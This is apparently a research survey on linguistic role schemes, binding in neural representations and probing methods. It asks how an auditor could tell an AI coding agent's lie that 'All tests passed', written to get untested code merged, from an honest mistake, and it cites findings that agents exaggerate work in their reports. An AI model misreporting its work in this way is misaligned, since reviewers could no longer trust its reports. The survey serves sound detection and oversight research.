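These problems are typical of fixed lists. David Dowty, in *Thematic Proto-Roles and Argument Selection* (1991), argued that a short list of roles can't have clear boundaries, while a list long enough to have them breaks into so many roles that it is useless for stating general rules. Dowty kept only two roles, Proto-Agent and Proto-Patient, and made both a matter of degree. A participant is more agent-like the more of the first set of properties it has, and more patient-like the more of the second:

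| Proto-Agent properties | Proto-Patient properties |
|---|---|
| Takes part by choice (volition) | Changes state |
| Senses or perceives | Measures out the event's progress |
| Causes a change in another participant | Is affected by another participant |
| Moves relative to another participant | Is stationary relative to another participant |
| Exists independently of the event | Does not exist independently of the event |

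A participant can have some properties from each column, or none. Someone who feels fear perceives, exists independently and is affected by something else, so they are less agent-like than someone who builds a house. Dowty predicted that when a verb has a subject and an object, the participant with the most Proto-Agent properties becomes the subject. Buyers and sellers have about the same number of these properties, which would explain why English has both "buy", with the buyer as subject, and "sell", with the seller as subject.

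Kako tested the idea in *Thematic role properties of subjects and objects* (2006) by asking people to rate the participants in sentences, including nonsense sentences such as "The rom mecked the zarg". With real verbs, people rated subjects as more agent-like and objects as more patient-like.

Reisinger and colleagues applied the method to newspaper sentences. They turned the properties into plain questions, such as how likely it is that a participant caused the event, chose to be involved, was aware of being involved or changed state. They picked one annotator who had agreed well with others in a pilot. This annotator spent about 350 hours answering the questions for more than 9,000 participants, on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The annotator's average agreement with the five other most active annotators was 0.576, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

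The annotator's ratings for the subject of "kill" differed widely across three sentences, although PropBank, VerbNet and FrameNet gave all three subjects the same roles:

| Who killed | Caused it | Chose to | Was aware | Is sentient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An untrained person in a botched job | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| An antibody | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An assassin | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The first and third rows differ much as an honest mistake differs from a lie. The outcome is the same, but the doer's relation to the act is different. Across the dataset, the ratings formed about 800 different combinations, most of them rare. Some of that variety must come from the annotator's uncertainty, but the three killings show that some of it is real.

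*Computational linking theory* (White, Reisinger and colleagues, 2016) uses models to compare fixed roles and properties as rival theories of how participants map onto subjects and objects. White and others also released a second dataset that year, drawn from web text. *An Argument-Marker Model for Syntax-Agnostic Proto-Role Labeling* (Opitz and Frank, 2019) reports that this dataset has two sets of ratings for each participant and 14 refined properties, compared with 18 properties in the first dataset. One of the new questions was whether the event happened for the participant's benefit, which comes close to asking about purpose.

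Adding a new property may require fairly few labeled examples. Rudinger and colleagues trained a network to predict the ratings from text. When trained on all the other properties as well, the network was about as accurate with 5% of a property's examples as it was with 50% when trained on that property alone. They tested this on only two properties, and neither involved beliefs or goals.

The first dataset also excludes the kind of clause that matters most in the reviewer example. Reisinger and colleagues removed verbs under negation and verbs in embedded clauses. They also removed participants that were themselves clauses, because most of their questions make no sense for a clause. In "The agent told the reviewer that the tests had passed", they could have asked about the agent and the reviewer, but not about "that the tests had passed".

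### Endpoints, purposes and attitudes

Events differ in whether they have a built-in endpoint, a distinction that Zeno Vendler's *Verbs and Times* (1957) made standard. An agent that was searching the code has searched it, because searching has no built-in endpoint, but an agent that was repairing a bug may never have repaired it, because a repair is complete only when the bug is fixed. In English, an agent searches code "for an hour" but repairs a bug "in an hour". Corfield, in *Davidson on events*, separates an event with an endpoint into an activity and a change of state: brushing the crumbs off a table consists of the brushing and the removal of the crumbs. One property in Dowty's list, measuring out an event's progress, applies to events with endpoints, since a half-mown lawn shows that the mowing is half done.

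In a list with the single label "repair", that label would apply equally to an attempt, a half-finished job and a success. Losing these distinctions is a serious problem for coding agents, because Yang and colleagues found that agents' false reports more often exaggerated work they had done than made up work they hadn't. FrameNet preserves some of this information. Its manual (Petruck, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) includes a test for whether words belong in the same frame, based on how the events they describe unfold in time.

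A purpose clause, such as "in order to get the code merged", names an event that may never happen. Xposition, an online catalogue of preposition meanings, notes that someone can complete an action without achieving its purpose. If an agent writes a message in order to get the code merged, that was its purpose even if the reviewer rejects the code. A merge that follows an honest report also doesn't show that the agent wrote the report to get the code merged. The order of events in a log therefore can't establish a purpose, and an annotator can't draw a box around one in a picture.

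Attitude verbs, such as "believe", "want" and "intend", take a clause that need not be true. "The agent believes that the tests passed" can be true when the tests failed. "Know" is an exception, since nobody can know that the tests passed unless they did. The position of "not" changes the meaning. An agent that has never considered the tests does not believe that they passed, but that doesn't mean it believes that they failed. Deception involves one attitude inside another, because the deceiver wants someone else to believe something. Identifying such states in a model is a separate problem from writing them down.

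### Why relational words may be harder

Dedre Gentner's *Why Nouns Are Learned before Verbs* (1982) offered an explanation for why children's first words are mostly names for things. A cup or a dog stands out from its surroundings before anyone names it, because its parts move together. Relations have no such natural boundaries, so languages divide them differently. In "The bottle floated into the cave", the English verb gives the manner of movement and "into" gives the path. Spanish usually puts the path in the verb ("entered") and adds the floating separately. Children therefore must learn how their language divides relations before they can learn its verbs.

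If Gentner is right, an auditor should expect a model's relational concepts to match English verbs less well than its object concepts match English nouns. Hewitt and colleagues' doubts about describing models in existing words would then be most serious for words for actions.

Gillette, Gleitman and colleagues gave a different explanation in *Human Simulations of Vocabulary Learning* (1999). They showed adults silent videos of mothers talking to young children, with a beep wherever the mother had said a particular word. The adults correctly guessed about 45% of the nouns but only 15% of the verbs. They already knew how English divides up relations, so Gentner's explanation can't account for their difficulty with verbs. A scene usually contains several relations and doesn't show which one the speaker has in mind. When one child hands another a toy, the mother might say "give", "take", "share"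 or "thank". The adults did much better when they could also see the structure of the sentence.

Twila Tardif's *Nouns Are Not Always Learned before Verbs* (1996) found that toddlers learning Mandarin used a greater variety of verbs than nouns. This weakens Gentner's claim that children must learn nouns first, but it does not show that languages divide up relations as uniformly as they divide up objects.

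The two explanations suggest different remedies. If Gentner is right, an auditor should be wary of whole verbs and search for smaller pieces of meaning that many languages combine differently, such as causing, choosing and changing, which are close to Dowty's properties. If Gillette and Gleitman are right, the verbs may be fine but pictures define them poorly, and an auditor should use sentences as examples instead.

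### The reviewer example under each scheme

In both cases below, the agent sends the reviewer the message "All tests passed." Let p stand for what this conveys, that the agent ran the tests and they passed. In the honest mistake, the agent misread the test output, and in the lie, it wrote the message to get untested code merged. The proto-role entries are the answers an annotator would plausibly give.

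| Scheme | Honest mistake | Lie | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's events | A telling of p by the agent to the reviewer | The same | No |
| Fillmore's 1968 roles | Agentive: agent; Dative: reviewer; Objective: p | The same | No |
| PropBank, "tell" | ARG0: agent; ARG1: p; ARG2: reviewer | The same | No |
| VerbNet, "tell" | Agent: agent; Recipient: reviewer; Topic: p | The same | No |
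| FrameNet, Statement | Speaker: agent; Addressee: reviewer; Message: p | The same | No |
| PropBank, "deceive" | Does not apply | ARG0: agent; ARG1: reviewer; ARG2: the tests | Only if the annotator already knows |
| VerbNet, "trick" | Does not apply | Agent: agent; Patient: reviewer; Predicate: merging the code | Only if the annotator already knows |
| FrameNet, Deception_scenario | Does not apply, on the strict reading | Deceiver: agent; Victim: reviewer; Topic: the tests; Phenomenon: the message | Only if the annotator already knows |
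| FrameNet, Purpose | Goal: reviewer informed; Means: the message | Goal: code merged; Means: the message | Here, but not in general |
| Endpoints | A finished test run, then a message | A message with no test run | Here, but not in general |
| Proto-roles, "tell" | Agent caused it, chose it, was aware of it | The same | No |
| Proto-roles, "mislead" | Agent caused it, did not choose it, was unaware of it | Agent caused it, chose it, was aware of it | Yes |
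| Attitudes | Agent believes p | Agent believes p is false | Yes |

Most of the schemes fail to distinguish the two cases because they describe the act of telling, which is the same in both. PropBank, VerbNet and FrameNet can mark the lie, but only after the annotator has chosen "deceive" or the deception frame over "tell". To make that choice, the annotator must already have decided whether the statement is a lie, which is what the auditor was trying to find out.

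An agent's purpose doesn't settle whether it is lying when it reports that the tests passed, because an agent that honestly believes they passed may also report this to get its code merged, as a human programmer would. A missing test run doesn't settle it either, because an agent might mistake an old result for a new one and sincerely report a run that never happened.

The proto-role questions distinguish the two cases better when applied to "mislead" than to "tell". In both cases the agent chose to send a message and knew it was sending one, so volition and awareness are equally high for the telling, but they differ for the misleading. The auditor can establish that the reviewer was misled by comparing the message with the command log and checking that the reviewer believed it, without first deciding whether the agent lied. The auditor can then ask whether the agent chose to mislead the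 reviewer and knew it was doing so. University of Arkansas course notes also separate misleading from intent when they define inadvertent deception as unintentionally causing someone to have a false belief. The ratings still don't record what the reviewer came to believe or what the agent hoped would follow.

A complete description of the lie combines an event with three attitudes, where a is the agent and r the reviewer:

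∃e [tell(e) ∧ Agent(e, a) ∧ Recipient(e, r) ∧ Message(e, p)]

Believes(a, not p)

Wants(a, Believes(r, p))

Wants(a, Merges(r, the code))

For an honest agent that also hopes for a merge, only the second line changes, to Believes(a, p). An annotator can fill in the first line from the message. Both agents wrote the same words, so the annotator needs other evidence for the second line, such as the command log, the agent's behaviour across many runs or its activations.

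## Why single labels lose who did what to whom

A list of labels can't record who told whom, so it misses even the first line of that description of the lie. The loss is easiest to see when the participants could swap places, as in "The agent deceives the reviewer" and "The reviewer deceives the agent".

### Adding up concepts

Suppose a model represents a sentence by adding one vector (a list of numbers) for each concept in it. Researchers who use linear probes and SAEs often assume something like this. For example, "agent" could be (2, 1), "reviewer" (0, 3) and "deceives" (1, 1). "The agent deceives the reviewer" is then represented as (2, 1) + (1, 1) + (0, 3) = (3, 5). "The reviewer deceives the agent" is the sum of the same three vectors, so it is also (3, 5). No probe, however complex, could tell the sentences apart, because its input would be the same for both.

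A network has to record which item fills which place, as well as which items are present. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". The problem also arises in arithmetic, where 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4, and in computer code.

A model could represent who did what to whom with a separate concept for every combination, such as "agent as deceiver" and "reviewer as victim". McCoy and colleagues think this unlikely, because the model would have to learn an independent vector for every word in every position, or 500,000 vectors for 10,000 words and 50 positions. Nothing would connect "reviewer as victim" to "reviewer as deceiver" either, so a model trained only on text about deceived reviewers could not represent a reviewer who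 deceives.

### Binding a word to a role

A tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, needs far fewer vectors. Each word or other item (a filler) has one vector f, and each role has one vector r. In the example above, 10,000 fillers and 50 roles would need 10,050 vectors. The tensor product f ⊗ r multiplies every number in f by every number in r, which gives a grid of numbers, and the whole sentence is the sum of these grids:

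h = Σ f ⊗ r

To work through the example, let the role vectors be (1, 0) for the deceiver and (1, 1) for the victim, and keep the earlier vectors for "agent" and "reviewer". The verb adds the same grid to both sentences, so it can be left out. Writing a semicolon between the rows of a grid, the agent deceiving the reviewer gives:

agent ⊗ deceiver + reviewer ⊗ victim = [2 0; 1 0] + [0 0; 3 3] = [2 0; 4 3]

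With the participants swapped, the result is different:

reviewer ⊗ deceiver + agent ⊗ victim = [0 0; 3 0] + [2 2; 1 1] = [2 2; 4 1]

A calculation called unbinding recovers the filler of a role. It uses a vector u that gives 1 when multiplied with that role's vector and 0 with every other role's vector. For the deceiver, u is (1, −1). Multiplying each row of the first grid by u gives 2×1 + 0×(−1) = 2 and 4×1 + 3×(−1) = 1. The result is (2, 1), the vector for "agent". The same calculation on the second grid gives (0, 3), the vector for "reviewer". For the victim, u is (0, 1), which gives "reviewer" for the first grid and "agent" for the second.

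Unbinding is exact only if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If each role vector has two numbers, exact unbinding is therefore possible for at most two roles. With more roles, unbinding can still work approximately.

Each role also has to be tied to a particular event. Suppose the agent deceives the reviewer and a tester deceives the manager. If the only roles are "deceiver" and "victim", the sum is the same as when the agent deceives the manager and the tester deceives the reviewer, because the deceivers and victims are the same in both cases. Davidson's notation avoids this by giving each event its own variable. A tensor product representation would need something similar, such as separate roles for the deceiver in each clause.

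### Fitting the formula to real models

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether activations have this form. They generated 29,645 sentences like "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs (see, help, visit, teach and call). They ran the sentences through three language models and three embedding models, which represent each text as a single vector. For the language models, they used the last layer's activations at the full stop.

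They then trained a small network, restricted to the tensor product formula, to reproduce these vectors. It received each sentence as three filler-role pairs, such as "actor" with subject, "see" with verb and "chef" with object. It learned the filler vectors, the role vectors and a final linear step that reshapes the grid to match the model's activations.

| Model | Type | R² of the formula | Feature quality, ordinary SAE | Feature quality, SAE built from the formula |
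|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding | 0.94 | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding | 0.92 | 92.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding | 0.90 | 80.8% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Language | 0.71 | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language | 0.64 | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language | 0.74 | 97.9% | 99.9% |

R² is the share of the variation between sentences that the formula accounts for. Zhang and McCoy suggest that R² is lower for the language models because training doesn't explicitly require them to summarise the sentence in the activation at the full stop.

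A high R² alone is weak evidence that the activations encode roles, because a plain sum of word vectors would also explain some of the variation. Probe accuracy is better evidence. If the activations encoded only which two occupations a sentence mentioned, a probe for the subject would be right about half the time. The subject probe for EmbeddingGemma was right on 99.8% of new sentences, and the probes on the language models were also highly accurate.

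Another test is evidence against the idea that each combination of noun and role has its own unrelated vector. The researchers refitted the formula for the embedding models after removing every sentence that had any of seven nouns as its subject or any of seven other nouns as its object. The average R² was 0.95 on sentences with these unseen combinations, compared with 0.97 on other new sentences. If the vector for "artist as subject" were unrelated to the one for "artist as object", the formula could not have predicted the first from the second.

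The formula also explains why linear probes work. Zhang and McCoy built probes without training them on labels. They undid the final linear step, unbound the chosen role and compared the result with each filler's vector. These operations are all linear, so they combine into a single set of probe weights. The resulting probes were about as accurate as trained ones for EmbeddingGemma but less accurate for ModernBERT, where they scored 89.6% on subjects, compared with 99.3% for trained probes.

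They built SAEs in a similar way, with one feature for each pairing of a word and a role. Feature quality in the table is the probability that a feature is more active on a sentence containing its pair than on one without it, so guessing would score 50%. The ordinary SAEs had a harder task because they weren't given the pairs in advance, but they still learned many features that tracked a word in a particular role.

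A feature can record a role that its description leaves out. For example, one feature might be active when a reviewer is the subject and another when a reviewer is the object. If a language model labels both "mentions of reviewers", an auditor can't tell from the labels which role each feature records, even though the SAE separated them.

### Subject or agent?

Zhang and McCoy fitted the formula using only active sentences. In each one, the grammatical subject is also the first noun and the participant who does the seeing or helping. The fitted "subject" role could therefore stand for a grammatical position, a place in the word order or a thematic role. An auditor needs to know which, because in a passive sentence such as "The reviewer was deceived by the agent", the reviewer is the subject but the agent is the deceiver.

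One of their other experiments does include passives. The model reads that the linguist will see the student, then completes a sentence about who the student will be seen by. Replacing activations with ones from a prompt with a different subject changed the answer, and changes calculated from the formula had almost exactly the same effect (a correlation of 0.9998 in OLMo-2-13B). This shows that the model can use the subject of an active sentence to complete a passive one, but not that it represents the linguist the same way in both.

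McCoy and colleagues applied the formula to a wider range of tasks and models, and edited the activations directly. In the activations for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they changed the role of "clever" from subject adjective to object adjective, and the model behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The role in this example is again a grammatical position.

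Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, separated grammar from thematic roles. They tested four older models: BERT, GPT2-Small, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion). For each of 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author", they wrote a passive version with the same meaning, "The author was saved by the lawyer", and a version with the roles reversed, "The author saved the lawyer". They used cosine similarity to measure which version was closer to the original.

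In all four models, the reversed sentence was closer to the original than the passive version was. The effect was weakest in Llama 2, where the reversed sentence would be closer in an estimated 77% to 91% of cases. But people who rated the same kinds of pairs judged the passive version more similar.

A small group of units might still record the roles while the rest respond to grammar. To check, Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 more sentences in 12 constructions, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They used the difference between two sentences' activations to train linear classifiers to predict whether both sentences had the same giver. They trained each classifier on ten constructions and tested it on the other two.

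Accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The fifth layer of GPT2 did best, averaging between 59% and 67%, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which constructions the researchers held out.

The attention heads did much better. An attention head is a component that sets weights for how much each word's activations draw on those of every other word. The researchers gave a classifier ten of these weights per sentence, such as those from the verb to each of the two people. The best head in BERT reached 79% accuracy, which hardly changed with the number of grammatical differences between the sentences. In this head, the weight from the verb to the giver was higher than the weight from the verb to the recipient in most constructions. The researchers tested heads only in BERT, because in the other three models a word can't draw on later words.

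### Reconciling the two results

Zhang and McCoy's formula predicts the similarity result if its roles are grammatical positions. "The lawyer saved the author" binds "lawyer" to the subject role. The passive version ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and the reversed version ("The author saved the lawyer") both bind "author" to that role instead. The passive version also changes the construction, so it should be further from the original than the reversed version is. If the roles were purely thematic (who acts and who is acted on), the passive version would bind the same words to the same roles as the original, so it should be closer than the reversed version.

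Cosine similarity can also hide roles that a probe would recover. In the worked example above, the grids for the agent deceiving the reviewer and the reviewer deceiving the agent have a cosine similarity of 0.85, yet unbinding tells them apart perfectly. In general, swapping two participants changes the representation by

(f₁ − f₂) ⊗ (r₁ − r₂)

which is small whenever the two role vectors are close together. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, found a similar gap in relations between words. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, cosine similarity barely distinguished synonyms from antonyms, but a linear probe identified antonyms with up to 98% accuracy.

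The same expression may help explain why Denning and colleagues' classifiers did badly on hidden units. The change in activations depends on f₁ − f₂, so swapping "man" and "woman" shifts them in a different direction from swapping another pair of nouns. Their classifier had to find one boundary that worked for all fifty sets of sentences. Attention weights between a verb and a noun depend much less on the choice of noun, so the attention test was probably easier. A probe that identifies the giver, like Zhang and McCoy's subject probe, would be a fairer test of the hidden units.

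Denning and colleagues' data contain some signs of thematic roles in the hidden units. In GPT2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, sentence pairs that differed in just one grammatical feature had more similar hidden-unit activations when their roles matched than when their roles were opposite. When the sentences differed in two or three features, this effect disappeared or reversed.

Zhang and McCoy also used newer models, and two of their language models are larger than any that Denning and colleagues tested. Size alone probably doesn't explain the results, since Llama 2 did no better than GPT2, which is about sixty times smaller.

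Both teams mostly read a single vector for the whole sentence, but the model may record who did what at the tokens for the participants. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports the related finding that when Llama-3.1-70B reads about objects being moved between boxes, it does not encode the overall state of the boxes at the final token. Denning and colleagues also tried averaging over all the tokens in their first experiment and got similar results, but averaging could blur a difference between tokens.

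To separate the remaining explanations, researchers could train a subject probe on Zhang and McCoy's active sentences, then apply it to "The author was saved by the lawyer". The probe would return "author" if it tracked the subject or the first noun, and "lawyer" if it tracked the thematic role. A sentence such as "It was the author who the lawyer saved" would separate the subject from the first noun. Running the test on all ten models at several tokens would show whether the disagreement comes from the models or the methods.

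### Roles learned from ordinary text

Roles may be easier for models to represent in natural text, where plausibility often reveals them. For example, a boy is more likely to kick a ball than a ball is to kick a boy. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small language models on Wikipedia articles. The models had between 0.4 million and 57 million parameters, not counting their word vectors. The researchers tested them on questions such as "Who took a walk?", each answered by a phrase in a given sentence, and scored the overlap between the predicted and correct phrases out of 100.

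With the main layers frozen, the largest model scored 44.7, compared with 26.1 for an untrained network of the same design. Training all its layers on the questions raised the score to 65.8. The model had therefore learned a good deal about roles from Wikipedia, but less than half of what it could learn with labelled examples. Part of the frozen models' scores may come from their word vectors, which the researchers still trained on the task.

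They also found neurons that were selectively active for agents, places or times. Removing the "agent" neurons harmed the smallest models, but in larger ones these neurons interfered with the task. An auditor who correctly labelled a neuron "agent" based on when it is active could still be wrong about what it contributes.

### The direction of a relation

Diera and Scherp also tested whether probes pick up the direction of a relation, using relations between words instead of roles in events. They put pairs of words into neutral sentences such as "The word animal relates to dog" and trained probes to recognise whether one word was more general (hypernymy) or more specific (hyponymy) than the other. They then reversed the pairs and swapped the correct answers to match. A probe that used direction would be equally accurate on the original and reversed pairs.

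In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 88% to 81% on hypernymy, but from 89% to 65% on hyponymy. In GPT-2, accuracy on hyponymy fell from 74% to 45%. The probes had learned partly the direction and partly something else, perhaps which kinds of word tend to appear in each type of pair. An auditor who checked only the original order would have overestimated how well the probes had learned the direction.

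The researchers also looked for the relations in SAE features. They ranked the features by their weight in a probe and, in Llama 3.1 8B, selected the top 256 of 32,768 for each relation. Adding these features to unrelated word pairs raised the share that the probe assigned to the chosen relation by 66 to 79 percentage points. Removing them from related pairs made the probe stop predicting the correct relation in 24% to 62% of cases. The effects were much weaker in the two smaller models. These experiments measured the probe's predictions, so they can't show that the language model itself uses the features. They do suggest that an auditor shouldn't expect to find each relation in a single feature with a single label.

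### Earlier tests of position and volition

Some older models also confused position with role when answering questions. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022), in *The Curious Case of Control*, gave models sentences such as "Avery told Casey to come" and "Avery promised Casey to come", then asked who came. The answer is Casey after "told" and Avery after "promised". Sentences of the "told" type were about fifty times as common in a sample of web text, yet several models did better on "promised". Their answers fitted a rule of choosing the first name. Answers from two other models, T5 and T0, fitted a role-based rule of choosing the person who was told or promised something.

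The researchers then tested the models on two of Dowty's proto-role properties: volition, which can help separate a lie from an honest mistake, and change of state. They balanced the yes-or-no questions so that guessing would score 50%. On volition, GPT-3 scored 77% after seeing three examples, GPT-J 69% and T0 60%. On change of state, only GPT-3 beat chance, with 61%.

T0 had seemed the most sensitive to roles in the earlier task, so tracking who was acted on and judging whether someone acted on purpose may be separate abilities. These tests measured the models' answers, and a model can represent a property without using it in its answers. Human ratings of volition could instead serve as labels for a probe on the activations.

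### Reading whole statements

Propositional probes try to recover complete statements from a model's activations. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built them for Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Given "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru.", the method should return LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru). It works in three steps:

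1. Find the names. At each token, a probe compares the activation with one direction for each name on a list. It returns the best match, or nothing if no match is strong enough.
2. Find the attributes. Separate probes do the same for countries, foods and occupations.
3. Test which belong together. For each attribute, the method calculates a binding score with every name it found and picks the name with the highest score.

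The binding score relies on an earlier discovery that the activation for "Alice" is roughly the sum of a vector for the name and a second vector that works like a tag. "Laos" has a matching tag, and "Bob" and "Peru" share a different one. This solves the binding problem differently from the tensor product, because the name and the attribute stay at separate tokens and the tags link them.

Feng and colleagues looked for the part of the activations that holds the tags. They first moved the tags to their midpoint, which made them identical. The model then gave the right country a probability of about 0.5, no better than chance. Next, they calculated which small changes to a name and a country, made together, would raise this probability. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to capture the tags. Swapping two people's activations in those dimensions alone made the model swap their countries.

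The researchers trained the probes on template sentences about two people, each with a country, a food and an occupation. They tested the probes on new template passages, on short stories with the same facts and on Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they also asked the model about each fact. The table shows the share of passages with all six facts correct and the overlap, which is the number of correct statements divided by the number of distinct statements that appear in the probe's answer, the true list or both.

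| Passages | Probes, all six correct | Probes, overlap | Asking the model, all six correct | Asking the model, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |
| Templates, after "Always answer the opposite" | 98% | 0.99 | 7% | 0.49 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly | 9% | 0.68 | 0% | 0.00 |

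These results depend on binding. When the researchers replaced the fifty dimensions with random ones, the probes did not get all six facts right in any passage, and the overlap fell to about a third. Chance would give the same overlap, because if three of six statements are right, the two lists share three of nine different statements.

However, many of the errors on the Spanish stories come from the lists of concepts. The probes found the right names in 92% of these passages, the right countries in 88%, the right occupations in 74% and the right foods in only 58%. If these errors were independent, all four would be right in about 35% of passages, so most passages would contain a mistake even with perfect binding.

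The last two rows of the table matter most to an auditor. When an instruction or extra training made the model give false answers, the probes still recovered most of the facts in the passage. In the reviewer example, a similar probe might recover that the tests never ran even while the agent reported that they had passed. But bias can affect the binding itself. In a test with gender stereotypes, the probes were less biased than the model's answers, but they still did better when a person's gender fitted the stereotype for their job.

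The method also depends on a fixed list of 14 to 60 entries for each category. When a passage included three people, the binding score didn't clearly separate the second from the third. The probes never have to identify a relation, because each category of attribute allows only one. For example, if the attribute is a country, the relation must be "lives in".

That shortcut fails for "The agent deceives the reviewer", since both participants belong to the same category and many relations could hold between them. The binding score is also symmetric ("agent" with "reviewer" scores the same as "reviewer" with "agent"), so it could show that the two are linked but not who deceived whom. Feng and colleagues leave the binding of participants to roles for future work.

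An earlier method keeps track of who did what to whom by writing out every candidate statement. The probes in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) turn each possible relation between two objects into a short sentence and encode it with a language model. The encoding depends on word order, so "the agent is deceiving the reviewer" and its reverse would be separate candidates. But someone has to list all the candidates, and 100 possible participants and 50 relations already produce 495,000 statements to test, before adding what the deceiver said or why.

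## Which labels have revealed plans

An auditor looking for plans can start by listing what the model might do next. This list is much shorter than a list of every possible statement about who does what, which would be impractical to write out. Several teams have labelled a model's activations with its later behaviour and found that the activations predicted that behaviour. In some of these experiments, changing the activations also changed what the model did.

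### Labelling a puzzle with the player's later moves

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays on an 8×8 grid with four boxes and four targets. Its designers gave it no explicit model of the game and no search procedure, so any planning had to come from training. The network solved 97.3% of new puzzles.

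The network has three layers. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the grid and updates them three times before each move. The researchers guessed that a network that plans would record, at each square, what is going to happen there. They chose two concepts:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction in which the agent will next move onto the square.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

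Each concept has five classes: up, down, left, right and never. Suppose the agent will push one box off a square to the right on move 5 and another box up off the same square on move 12. The square's box label is "right" until move 5, "up" until move 12 and "never" after that.

These labels depend on what this particular network goes on to do, so nobody can assign them by looking at the board alone. Bush and colleagues had to let the network finish each puzzle and then assign the labels from the record. By contrast, the people who labelled Broden's pictures didn't need to know anything about the networks that researchers would later dissect. Labels based on future behaviour also don't carry over from one network to another, so the researchers had to collect new games and train new probes even for earlier versions of the same network.

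The labels record what the agent did, even when it had first planned something else. If a probe correctly reads a plan that the agent later drops, the scoring counts this as an error, so the scores may understate how well the probes read plans.

### What the activations at one square predict

The researchers trained linear probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The smallest probes used only the 32 activations for one square in one layer. Others used a 3×3 block of squares. Baseline probes used the contents of the same board squares instead of the activations.

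Most squares are labelled "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always giving that answer. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which is the plain average of the F1 scores for the five classes. The F1 score for a class combines the share of the probe's answers naming that class that are correct with the share of that class's squares that the probe finds. A perfect probe has a macro F1 of 1.

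| Concept | Squares the probe sees | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction | 9 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | 1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction | 9 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed paths from boxes to targets. But the baseline was weak because its input covered at most nine squares, while the activations at one square can draw on the whole board. The comparison shows that the labels can't be read from nearby squares alone, but some of the probes' success could come from general information about the layout.

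### The same plan under other labels

Bush and colleagues also tried a simpler pair of concepts, which recorded whether the agent would visit a square again, or push a box off it again, but not the direction. The scores rose only slightly, which suggests that the network represents the direction too. Another pair recorded the direction in which the agent would leave a square and the direction in which a box would arrive. One-square probes did moderately worse on the agent's direction and slightly worse on the box's. This fits the rules of the game, since the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto it.

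The last alternative the researchers tested is probably the most obvious, since a plan is a sequence of actions. They labelled each moment of the game with the action the agent would take one step later, two steps later and so on up to ten. The probes trained on these labels took a whole layer as input and had 64 times as many parameters as the one-square probes. Even so, they were only a little more accurate than probes given the raw board.

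An auditor who had tried only labels organised by time would probably have concluded that the network doesn't plan, because a linear probe can't read off from its activations when it will follow each path. The activations do show which paths it will follow across the board, and a probe with 160 parameters recovered this plan using labels organised by place. The choice of labels therefore matters even among labels for future actions.

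### Changing the plan to change the moves

Accurate probes don't prove that the network plans. A network that chose each move by habit might still contain information from which a probe could work out the rest of the path. Bush and colleagues required three things of a planner: it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To test the last of these, they edited the activations:

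g′ = g + w

Here g is the 32 activations at a square, and w is the probe's weights for a class such as "never" or "left". Adding w to g pushes the activations towards that class.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the vector for "never" at the squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

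| Layer edited | Longer walk, probe's vectors | Longer walk, random vectors | Longer push, probe's vectors | Longer push, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can turn the agent away from it. The "never" part of the edits might work in a similar way, acting like a wall that the agent avoids one step at a time, without any plan. In support of this, the edits worked less well when the researchers left out "never", especially for the agent's own route.

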